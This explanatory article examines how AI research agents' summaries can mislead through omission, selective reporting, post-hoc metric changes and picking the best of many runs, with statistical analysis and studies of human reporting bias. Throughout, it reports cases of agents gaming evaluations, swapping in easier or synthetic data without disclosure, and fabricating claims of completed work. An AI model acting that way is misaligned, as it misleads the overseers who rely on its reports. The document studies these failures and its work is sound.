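# Omission and selective reporting in AI-written research summaries

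## What can an AI-written research summary leave out?

An AI research agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, a code interpreter and web search, that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human input. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes as a pipeline that creates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and drafts the manuscript. Agents also do smaller jobs for researchers, often producing a page or a few lines on what they tried, what they found and what to do next. Such a text is a decision summary, a short account of work done and choices made, written so that a person can decide without reading the full record.

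A decision summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader can't see what the agent left out. Human science has the same problem, called selective reporting, in which researchers report some results and not others depending on how they came out.

### From question to write-up

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of most automated research systems into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The user supplies a prompt, which may specify the question, the data and the measure of success, and gets back a finished piece of research.

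Most of what a summary might omit happens while the experiments are running. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one AI agent does research. The agent drafts an idea, searches the literature, then writes several versions of the experiment's code and runs them in parallel. If a version crashes, or a second model detects problems in its plots, the software marks it "buggy"; otherwise it counts as working. The agent builds new versions from these, some of them repairs and some refinements, which creates a branching tree of versions. The project moves through a prototype, a round of tuning, the main experiments and then ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time to see which parts matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best version, and the next stage starts from that version alone. The agent also repeats the chosen experiment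 with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, so the same method gets somewhat different scores.

Here, a run is one execution of an experiment or analysis, with its settings and result. A branch is a line of work within a project that the agent can continue or abandon. The tree that Yamada and colleagues describe is designed so that the agent abandons most branches.

Research projects vary widely in size, and the larger ones involve more work than anyone could fit into a paragraph. The system in *OmniScientist* (2026) executed code about 32 times per project on average in its experiment stage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. One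 agent, which was studying how to control the personas of language models, dropped its planned headline claim after an early test came back null. It scaled up a negative finding instead, then tested a rival method and found that the result overturned its new headline. A final attempt with another method, which ran for nine hours on three processors, also failed. None of this is misconduct, and most research by people goes much the same way.

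It all fits in the log, the full record of what an agent did, including its code, commands, outputs and intermediate results. For every version of an experiment, The AI Scientist-v2 stores the script, the plan behind it, any error message, the running time, the scores, the figures and the final status. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps a more deliberate record. It commits its plans before the experiments that use them, keeps a timeline of events, and lists each claim with its evidence, noting whether the claim is exploratory.

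A fact missing from a summary may also be missing from the logs. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each and asked for the code and logs with every paper. Of the 135 submissions, 128 came with inadequate files or records. These 128 typically lacked a timestamped plan, the training logs for each seed, or a record of attempted work.

### Why people read the summary instead

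The obvious reason a summary leaves things out is that the record of the work is so long. According to *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for examining such records, an agent may work for days or weeks, generate billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and delegate work to hundreds of sub-agents. One project it examines involved 554 tool calls by the lead agent, 79 launches of sub-agents and 8 context compactions, in which the software replaces the agent's older working text with a shorter version.

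Good record-keeping does not always make an agent's work easy to follow. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent searching for theorems kept a registry of its approaches and their status, but determining which had advanced, failed or been abandoned still took substantial review. *Atlas* (2026) addresses, as a research problem in its own right, how people can understand, evaluate and act on work that an agent did in their absence.

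The amount of such work is growing fast, at least inside the companies that build the models. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. A November follow-up with the same main title estimates that in October agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. A Russian news report on the follow-up, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent time had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. These are one company's internal measurements, and OpenAI is not a typical employer, but a researcher who receives 5.7 days of work every day will not read all of it in full.

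Researchers also have AI agents write up the work. OpenAI's September account lists communicating findings, status and decisions as one of six phases of research work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they make that decision from a report the agent wrote about its own work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of such reports often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, though they may be deciding whether to fund a direction, adopt a method or publish a result.

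### Four things that go missing

Approaches that the agent abandoned are the easiest to leave out, since they contribute nothing to the final result. A reader who doesn't know about them will assume that the agent set out to test the reported approach and that it worked more or less as planned. The reader may then overestimate the evidence for the method, because a method that worked after three similar methods failed is probably more fragile than one that worked on the first try. Another team may also waste time repeating the approaches that failed.

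A summary can also leave out failed runs, including runs that crash, runs that the agent stops early, and runs in which the method does no better than its baseline. If the summary contains no failures, the reader infers that the method works reliably and that the reported scores represent all the attempts. Omitting even purely technical crashes can bias the results, because crashes need not occur at random. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose designers keep the records of every failed trial because a system can appear to perform better simply by losing difficult runs to technical failures. For example, if a method runs out of memory on the largest datasets, the average over the remaining runs is correct but covers only the easier cases.

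A summary can leave out a post-hoc metric change, in which the agent changes its measure of success after seeing the results. Readers who don't know about the change will assume the metric was chosen in advance and treat the result as a passed test. The choice of metric can change the score even when the predictions stay the same. Luo and colleagues built an artificial task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes, with two equally justified metrics. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many different colours. They then deliberately mislabelled 30% of the most colourful test sequences. With the same predictions, a simple classifier scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one, and a summary could truthfully report either number. The problem isn't limited to artificial tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*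 (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, lists metric substitution and concealed negative results among the ways agents reach a stated goal.

Finally, a summary can leave out how many analyses were tried. A reader who sees one result and no count will normally assume there was only about one attempt. Luo and colleagues describe a simple case in which someone runs many methods on the test set (the data held back to measure final performance) and reports only one that did well. The reported score is real, but part of it may be luck, and a reader who doesn't know how many methods were tried can't adjust for that.

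Selective reporting can also involve whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to peer review, report the acceptances and never mention the rest. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three manuscripts they submitted to a workshop, one of which scored above the average acceptance threshold for human authors. Reporting only that an AI-written paper passed peer review would also have been accurate, but it would have given readers a quite different idea of the next manuscript's chances.

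The four overlap. An abandoned branch is made of runs, some of which may have failed and all of which add to the count. They are still worth separating because an agent can disclose one in a summary and leave out another. For example, it might report that it made twenty attempts but not that it changed the metric halfway through.

### Omission, fabrication and compression

Much of the worry about AI-written research concerns fabrication, or reporting a result that was never produced. Lee and colleagues recorded false claims of completed work in 68 of their 135 submissions. Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from the same benchmark by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but referred to something else. In one paper, the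 agent reported 0.1000 as a model's result. That value appeared 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

A summary can mislead by omission even when every number in it is real and correctly labelled. Luo and colleagues caught a clear case when they gave a system called Agent Laboratory a dataset with deliberately corrupted labels, so that no honest method should score much above 70%. One run scored 71%, but the agent's code evaluated the method on only a subset of the data. The finished paper did not mention this, so readers would have assumed the score was for the full dataset.

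A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it. Some facts in the source matter to the reader, and the summary's coverage is the share of those facts that it includes. A summary that gives one true sentence about a six-day project is faithful, but its coverage may be close to zero.

Every summary has to leave things out, so a short summary doesn't necessarily have low coverage. An omission is misleading, rather than harmless, if the missing fact would change the reader's decision or how confident the reader should be in making it. In one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues followed, four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, until the agent fixed it. A reader deciding whether to believe the paper doesn't need to know this, but someone budgeting for the next project might want to. Whether an omission matters depends on who is reading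 and what they have to decide, and an agent that writes for an unspecified reader has to guess both.

### An invented project

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to find a better way of spotting defective parts in photographs. The agent launches 26 runs, of which six crash or are stopped by the agent. Of the 20 that finish, 8 are on a branch it later abandons and 12 are on the branch it keeps. Its main metric is at first accuracy, the share of all parts that the method classifies correctly. After the 14th finished run, it switches to F1, which combines the share of flagged parts that are defective with the share of defective parts that are flagged. The run with the highest F1 on the kept branch beats the baseline, the company's existing method, by 1.9 points. The agent writes in its summary only that the new method beats the baseline by 1.9 points.

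| What the log contains | What a reader of the summary would probably assume |
|---|---|
| 26 launched runs, of which 20 finished | One planned comparison, perhaps repeated a few times |
| 6 runs that crashed or that the agent stopped | Nothing went wrong |
| 8 finished runs on an abandoned branch | The agent tried one approach, and it worked |
| 12 finished runs on the kept branch, each with its own score | 1.9 points is the method's usual lead |
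| A switch from accuracy to F1 after the 14th finished run | The agent chose the metric before it had any results |

The switch from accuracy to F1 may have been a good idea. If only 3% of the parts are defective, a program that never flags anything is 97% accurate but useless, and F1 would reveal that. But the agent already had 14 sets of results when it made the change, and a manager who learned that would want to see the accuracy figures too before replacing the existing method. The omission of the six lost runs is harder to judge because it depends on why they failed. If a disk filled up, the manager doesn't need to know about them. But if training kept breaking down on photographs taken in poor light, and the factory has poor light, those runs may be the most useful information in the log.

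## Why does it matter how many analyses were tried?

The manager in the invented example knows that the new method beat the old one by 1.9 points, but not that the agent picked this result from many runs. The number of runs matters because each extra run is another chance to get a good score by luck. The size of this effect is fairly easy to calculate, and the simplest case is statistical tests.

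A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out significant about one time in twenty.

### Twenty tests

Suppose someone runs k independent tests of effects that don't exist, with a significance threshold of a. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

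1 − (1 − a)^k.

Someone who runs independent tests of twenty useless treatments, using the usual 0.05 significance threshold, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one that seems to work. If the write-up mentions only that one, with a correctly calculated p-value of 0.03, the reader will think that luck had a 3% chance of producing the result, because they don't know about the other nineteen tests.

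A reader who knows the number of tests, k, can correct for it. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold, a, by k, so with twenty tests only a p-value below 0.0025 counts. Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026) used a refinement of this in *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* to test whether more detailed instructions improved an AI agent's results. They ran six tests. Without correction, these would have had a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive if the tests were independent and the instructions made no difference. They compared the smallest p-value with a/6, the next with a/5 and so on, and all six results stayed significant.

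### The best of twenty runs

Many machine-learning results come without a p-value, but selection still distorts them. When an agent runs several versions of a method and reports the highest score, the gain looks larger than it is.

To see by how much, suppose that k runs are equally good and that their scores differ only by luck. Each score is then m + s × Z, where m is the true average, s is the standard deviation of the noise (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average), and Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. The highest score is m plus s times the largest of the k draws. That largest draw is below some value x only if all k draws are, which has probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw is below x. Its expected value is

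E = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For most values of k there is no neat formula, but a computer can evaluate the integral in an instant.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 | Expected lead of the best run over the true average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
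| 12 | 46% | 1.63 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

The best run's lead over the average grows quickly with the first few runs and then slowly. Five runs already put the best score more than a standard deviation ahead, so an agent can get a flattering score without hundreds of runs.

In the invented project, 20 runs finished. Suppose that F1 scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that no run was truly better than the company's existing method. The best of the 20 would still beat that method by 1.87 points on average, almost exactly the gain reported in the summary. The best run would have a 44% chance of leading by at least 1.9 points, compared with 3% for a single run chosen in advance. Picking the best run could therefore explain the whole gain, although a method that really works could produce the same number.

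This calculation depends on several assumptions, including the number of runs. The agent reported the best run on the branch it kept, which had only 12 finished runs. If it chose that branch for reasons unrelated to the scores, the right count is 12 and the expected lead from luck falls to 1.63 points. But if it kept the branch because the highest score was there, it chose from all 20 runs. A summary that disclosed only 12 runs could therefore understate the search.

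The calculation also assumes the runs are independent, but an agent's runs often aren't. They usually share a test set, and each version may be a small modification of the one before. If every pair of scores has correlation r, part of the noise raises or lowers all the scores together, so it adds nothing to the highest score's lead. The expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 1.87 to 1.32.

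A free choice of metric has the opposite effect. With 20 runs and two metrics, the agent has 40 scores to choose from. If all 40 were independent and equally noisy, the best would average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. Accuracy and F1 come from the same predictions, so the real figure is between 1.87 (for 20 independent scores) and 2.16. Each additional metric, data subset or cut-off the agent could have chosen raises it slightly.

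The versions are unlikely to be equally good. If their true quality varies, the winner is probably better than average, but not by as much as its score suggests. For example, if true quality and luck both vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, then on average half of the winner's lead over the other versions will disappear in a new run. It is sensible to choose the method with the highest score, but that score is a bad estimate of how well the method works.

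### What happened when a winner ran again

In a real case, Moloshnikov and colleagues built a system that uses one language model to propose changes to a neural network, another to write the code and a third to record the results. One of its tasks was to improve a network that solves a wave equation. Certain quantities should stay constant as the wave moves, so the researchers measured how far they drifted in the network's solution. The system tried 50 ideas, training the network with a single random seed for each.

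The best configuration found in the search had an error of 0.00066, a 325-fold improvement on the unmodified network's 0.215. The researchers then trained the same configuration ten more times from new random starting points. All ten errors were higher than the search result, ranging from 0.00076 to 0.0033, and their mean of 0.0016 was 2.4 times as large.

The headline comparison also used an unusually bad run of the unmodified network. In ten further trainings, that network's error ranged from 0.129 to 0.194, always lower than in the run used for the comparison. With averages on both sides, the improvement is 103-fold. The headline ratio was roughly three times as large because it compared a lucky result for the winner with an unlucky one for the baseline.

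Moloshnikov and colleagues also retrained a configuration that they had selected for how closely the network satisfied the equation and its starting and boundary conditions. Its drift error was 0.00140 in the search and averaged 0.00142 after retraining. They hadn't selected this configuration for its drift error, so there was no reason to expect the search result to be unusually low by chance. Its average drift error was slightly lower than that of the configuration selected for low drift, though the two sets of results overlap heavily.

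The researchers attribute the contrast to a selection effect. One case is weak evidence for this, because even without selection any given training has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of eleven. But the result is what we would expect from selection. The improvement is also real, since even the worst retraining had an error almost 40 times smaller than the best training of the unmodified network. The paper's abstract gives both the 325-fold figure for the selected run and the average of more than 100-fold, but a summary could give only the first without saying anything false.

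When the gain is much larger than the noise, selection hardly matters. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the same system raised accuracy from 79.88% to 92.83%. The higher figure is the best of ten complete searches, which averaged 92.15%, so choosing the best one contributed about 0.7 of the 13 points. Those 0.7 points are 1.1 standard deviations, less than the 1.54 in the table for ten normal scores, but real scores needn't follow a bell curve. Each search also compared 250 candidates, but the system chose among them on separate validation data and used the test set only once at the end, so luck in that choice did not inflate the test score.

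### How a single analysis can go wrong

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who ran only one analysis can have reason to worry. The researcher could have run many other defensible analyses (the "forking paths"), and the data may have influenced which one they chose.

Suppose an analyst has data on equal numbers of men and women, and the treatment has no effect on either group. The analyst plots the data, notices a larger difference among the men, thinks of a plausible reason for it and tests only the men. The analyst ran only one test, but would have tested the women if they had shown the larger difference. The test therefore comes out significant whenever either group's would have, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, the same as if the analyst had tested both groups and reported the better result.

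P-hacking usually means deliberately trying or adjusting analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of the term because it suggests that researchers do this knowingly. Researchers who know they ran only one test then assume the criticism can't apply to them. Their defence would work if they had fixed the details of the test before seeing the data, but in the papers Gelman and Loken discuss, the researchers never claim to have done that.

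A general hypothesis leaves many such choices open. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths test change when its questions concern health care rather than the military. An effect only among men could fit the theory if men are more ideological, as could an effect only among women if women are more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide how to treat independents and which points on a seven-point scale count as Democrat.

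Researchers have the same freedom in real studies. Gelman and Loken compare two psychology papers from 2013 on how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both appeared in the same journal and reported significant results. Gelman and Loken also examine a paper on arm size and political attitudes, in which an effect in an American sample became significant only after the researchers removed two survey questions they considered unreliable. Removing the questions may have been reasonable, but the researchers had already seen the data.

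The agent in the invented project was in a similar position when it switched from accuracy to F1. It could truthfully say that F1 suits rare defects better and that it switched only once. But if a comfortable lead on accuracy would have kept it from switching, the results influenced its choice of metric. The 1.9 points then partly reflect that choice, even if the agent never compared the two metrics side by side.

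A p-value describes how often something would happen across all the datasets that chance could have produced, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with each of them. This means people can be criticised for analyses they never ran. That may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken admit that it is a somewhat paradoxical feature of p-values. A researcher might reply that a paper should report what the data showed, whatever anyone had expected. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this, but say that such a researcher can no longer claim that chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time. They also think the problem would be minor in studies with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. It is serious when the effect is small compared with the noise, which is also when a 1.9-point gain should worry the manager.

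One response is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible choices at each step, run every combination and report all the results. With two metrics, three ways of handling blurred photographs and four cut-offs for calling a part defective, the invented project would have 24 combinations. Which one the summary reports hardly matters if the new method does better in 22 of them, but matters a great deal if it does better in only 5. That count isn't a p-value, since the combinations share the same data, and researchers still have to decide which choices are defensible. People can disagree widely about that, as they did when dozens of teams analysed the same question about immigration in a study that researchers have since repeated with AI agents.

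### Four ordinary liberties

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how a few common choices by researchers affect the false-positive rate. They generated random data for experiments with 20 people in each group and no real effect. They analysed each dataset in several ways and counted how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05. Each rate comes from 15,000 simulated experiments.

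| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
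| All four | 60.7% |

Choosing among outcome measures also shows the effect of correlation. It involves three tests, which would give a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they were independent. Because the measures are correlated, the rate is only 9.5%, and Simmons and colleagues note that it rises as the correlation weakens. Combining all four choices produces about as many false positives as running 18 independent tests, though most researchers would see nothing unusual in any one of them.

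Deciding when to stop is also a choice. In another simulation, a researcher starts with 10 people per group, adds one person to each group at a time, tests for significance after each addition, and stops when the result is significant or the groups reach 50. This gives a false positive 22% of the time. An agent that keeps trying new versions until one beats the baseline, and then reports that success, is doing something very similar.

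Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that an incomplete report can make an impossible effect look convincing, even when everything in the report is true. They reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for the father's age, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

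They then published the full version. The study had included 34 students and a third song. The students had also answered ten other questions, including their political orientation and the square root of 100. The researchers had analysed the data after roughly every ten participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the difference was smaller and the p-value was 0.33. The longer report is consistent with the shorter one, but it gives readers strong reasons to doubt the result.

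Once the choices are this varied, dividing the threshold by k no longer works well. Simmons and colleagues considered and rejected this remedy, partly because it is unclear which choices, and how many, contributed to a given finding. They also doubted that publishing the data would be enough, because readers shouldn't have to reanalyse a dataset to discover how much depended on the father's age. The same applies to a manager who has a one-paragraph summary and a link to the log.

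### How often people report selectively

*Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles have cited Simmons and colleagues to suggest that a large share of published findings in psychology is false. The 60.7% figure can't support that conclusion, because the simulation assumes that no effect is real and that the researcher uses all four liberties. Finding out what researchers actually do requires comparing their publications with an independent record of their plans or results.

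Drug trials have such a record because companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, including unpublished ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, whose results were negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative or questionable.

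A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, when the true share was 51%. The drugs' apparent benefit was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs did better than a placebo in both sets of data, so selective reporting changed how well they seemed to work, much as it did for the agent's wave equation.

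In an update with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). By the update's own count, the figure for negative trials of the older drugs was 11%. The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. Rules requiring companies to register trials and report their results took effect in 2005 and 2007 and may have helped. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and the results of larger trials are less affected by chance.

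Researchers also change their measure of success. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) compared the published articles from 102 trials with the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment works. In the average trial, half of the outcomes on benefits and 65% of those on harms were missing or reported in too little detail for other researchers to use. The odds of full reporting were higher for statistically significant results than for non-significant ones, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms.

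Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence that they did. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* reports that among researchers from other trials who explained why they had left out results on benefits, the most common reasons included a lack of space, clinical importance or statistical significance. Lack of space would apply even more strongly to a one-paragraph summary.

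The trial studies leave open whether authors or journals are more responsible for unpublished results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) separated the two in *Publication bias in the social sciences* by following 221 survey experiments from a US programme that keeps a record of every study it runs on representative samples of Americans. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most of the loss therefore happened before any editor saw the work, when the researchers decided what was worth writing about. An agent makes the same decision when it chooses which results to include in a summary.

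Even when researchers published their experiments, they often left parts out. The programme makes its questionnaires public, so Franco and colleagues could check which parts of each design appeared in the paper. *Underreporting in political science survey experiments* (2015) found that 30% of papers left out experimental conditions, about 60% left out outcome measures, and about 80% did not report everything. *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments* (2016) found that about 40% of studies did not fully report their conditions and about 70% did not report all their outcomes.

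Some of those omissions were surely harmless, since a long questionnaire can contain questions nobody needs to read about. But the reported effects in psychology were about twice as large as the unreported ones, and about three times as likely to be significant. If the authors had left results out only to save space, we would have no reason to expect such a difference.

These studies put the rate of selective reporting by people between 30% and 80%, depending on what counts as an omission. The figures come from drug trials and survey experiments, where the paper can be compared with a plan. Most machine-learning research has no such plan, whether a person or an AI carries it out. Still, a fair comparison for an AI agent is a human researcher who often leaves things out, especially disappointing results.

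### In defence of exploring

Researchers need not limit themselves to one planned analysis. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data, and that they don't want statistical purity to hold back research. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) treats forking paths as interesting mainly for what they reveal about open-ended exploration and discovery, rather than for the damage they do to p-values. An agent that tries 26 versions of a defect detector may well find a better one than an agent that tries a single version.

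Simmons and colleagues agree that all researchers should explore their data. They ask only that researchers either report this work as exploratory or repeat the successful analysis, unchanged, on new data. Preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the results, can make the repeat credible.

Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, the team collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis with every decision fixed in advance. The second study would have had a 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate had been right, but it found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.59).

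An agent can often do this more easily than a psychologist, who needs new volunteers, because the agent needs only new seeds and some unused photographs. If the agent in the invented project had told the manager that 1.9 points was the best of 20 runs, and that it had changed the metric after the 14th, the manager would have had a good reason to ask for ten more runs of the winner before replacing anything.

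## Where between the experiments and the summary does information drop out?

An agent that has finished 20 runs usually produces a summary in several steps. Software picks which run goes forward, the agent writes notes on what it thinks each result means, and other software shortens those notes when they get too long. Subagents may also report on parts of the work. Finally, a model writes the summary, often in the style of a published paper. Facts can be lost at every stage, though the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

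### Choosing which run goes forward

The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory are open-source systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper. At each stage of The AI Scientist-v2, a language model picks the best version, and it may see the test scores. If it does, luck will probably inflate the winner's score. Luo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on this with both systems.

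The researchers invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each sequence "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, for example that the sequence contains exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red, and its first triangle comes before its first diamond. The agent has to build a program that learns to predict the labels. It gets 20,000 sequences for training, 5,000 for validation (comparing versions during development) and 10,000 for the final test. Because the researchers wrote both the rule and the data, they could vary one thing at a time and see how the agent's behaviour changed.

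To study selection, they collected 20 complete research projects for each system and took five candidates from each project's log, each a full cycle of design, training and evaluation. They chose five whose test scores ranked in the same order as their training and validation scores. Then they made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so the best candidate in training had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best. They ran the system's own selection step on each version ten times per project, for 200 choices per version. A selection step that ignored test scores, as it should, would choose the same candidates in both versions.

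| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

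The rate at which Agent Laboratory picked the candidate that was best in training fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist-v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it picked the worst candidate 49% of the time, which it never did with the original scores. Both changes are far too large to be chance. Agent Laboratory gives each candidate its own score between 0 and 1 and takes the highest, while The AI Scientist-v2 has a model compare all five at once and name the best. Seeing the candidates side by side may make a high test score harder to ignore, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

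About half the time in the reversed sets, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the method that did badly in development and then very well on the test set. A sensible researcher might avoid a method with the opposite pattern, because doing well throughout development and then very badly on the test set could indicate a bug. But the pattern it chose is at least as suspicious, so caution about bugs doesn't seem to explain the choice.

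Both systems used older models, so the percentages may be quite different for a current agent. But the weakness is partly in the software, because a selection step can only favour high test scores if the developers give it access to them. Selecting on validation data, as the system for tuning neural networks did in the previous section, avoids the problem whichever model is used.

Newer agents also sometimes pick results that were lucky, even when no built-in rule makes them do so. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 91 runs in which agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. They found four cases of agents built on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 breaking the evaluation's rules. In three of these, the agent reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

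### Shortcuts that don't reach the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents use test data to train their methods. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%, and checked for higher scores. They found no agent doing this in 20 runs of each system, but they did find agents changing the data. Besides the Agent Laboratory run that used only part of the dataset, they found another in which the agent created its own synthetic dataset. According to the log, it did so to make training and prototyping faster. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.

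In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up new data. Three of these runs reported a test accuracy of 100% and a fourth reported 97.48%, on a task where an honest method would get 70% or 80%. The final papers sometimes didn't mention the substitution, so a reader couldn't tell that the agent had swapped the task for an easier one. The researchers think the feedback inside these systems rewards shortcuts to a high score, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

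Their experiment on metrics used the shape-weighted and colour-weighted accuracies from the first section. They mislabelled test items so that one metric came out lower than the other, and varied which metric the instructions listed first. They ran each of the four combinations ten times. If an agent were picking the flattering metric, its choice should depend on which one was higher.

Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mainly on their order in the list. When the shape-weighted metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that metric was the lower of the two. When the colour-weighted metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape-weighted metric, which was higher, but three runs are too few to rule out coincidence. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of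 its 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither, using F1, training loss or a measure it had devised instead.

The researchers found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse, but a reader who asked for two metrics and got F1 still can't tell whether the agent dropped the others because they looked bad or for no reason.

Some information is lost before the first run. In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave the agents a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, named with random codes, and told them to choose four. The list included the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 attempts, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets, regardless of how the researchers had shuffled the list. The AI Scientist-v2's choices varied with the scores. When the scores were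 visible, 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the researchers removed them. Readers would interpret a paper's good results on four datasets differently if they knew that the agent had chosen from 20 and favoured the easy ones.

All of this evidence comes from experiments in which little else varied, so the causes are fairly clear, but it covers only two systems and one artificial task.

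### How agents read their own results

After an experiment produces a number, the agent decides what the number means. Later stages often use that verdict without going back to the number. Shi and colleagues checked how often such verdicts were right. Their evidence is observational, since they ran no agents and instead analyzed logs of 119 runs from existing benchmarks. A language model extracted what the agent had written about each experiment, and a program checked that every quotation appeared in the log.

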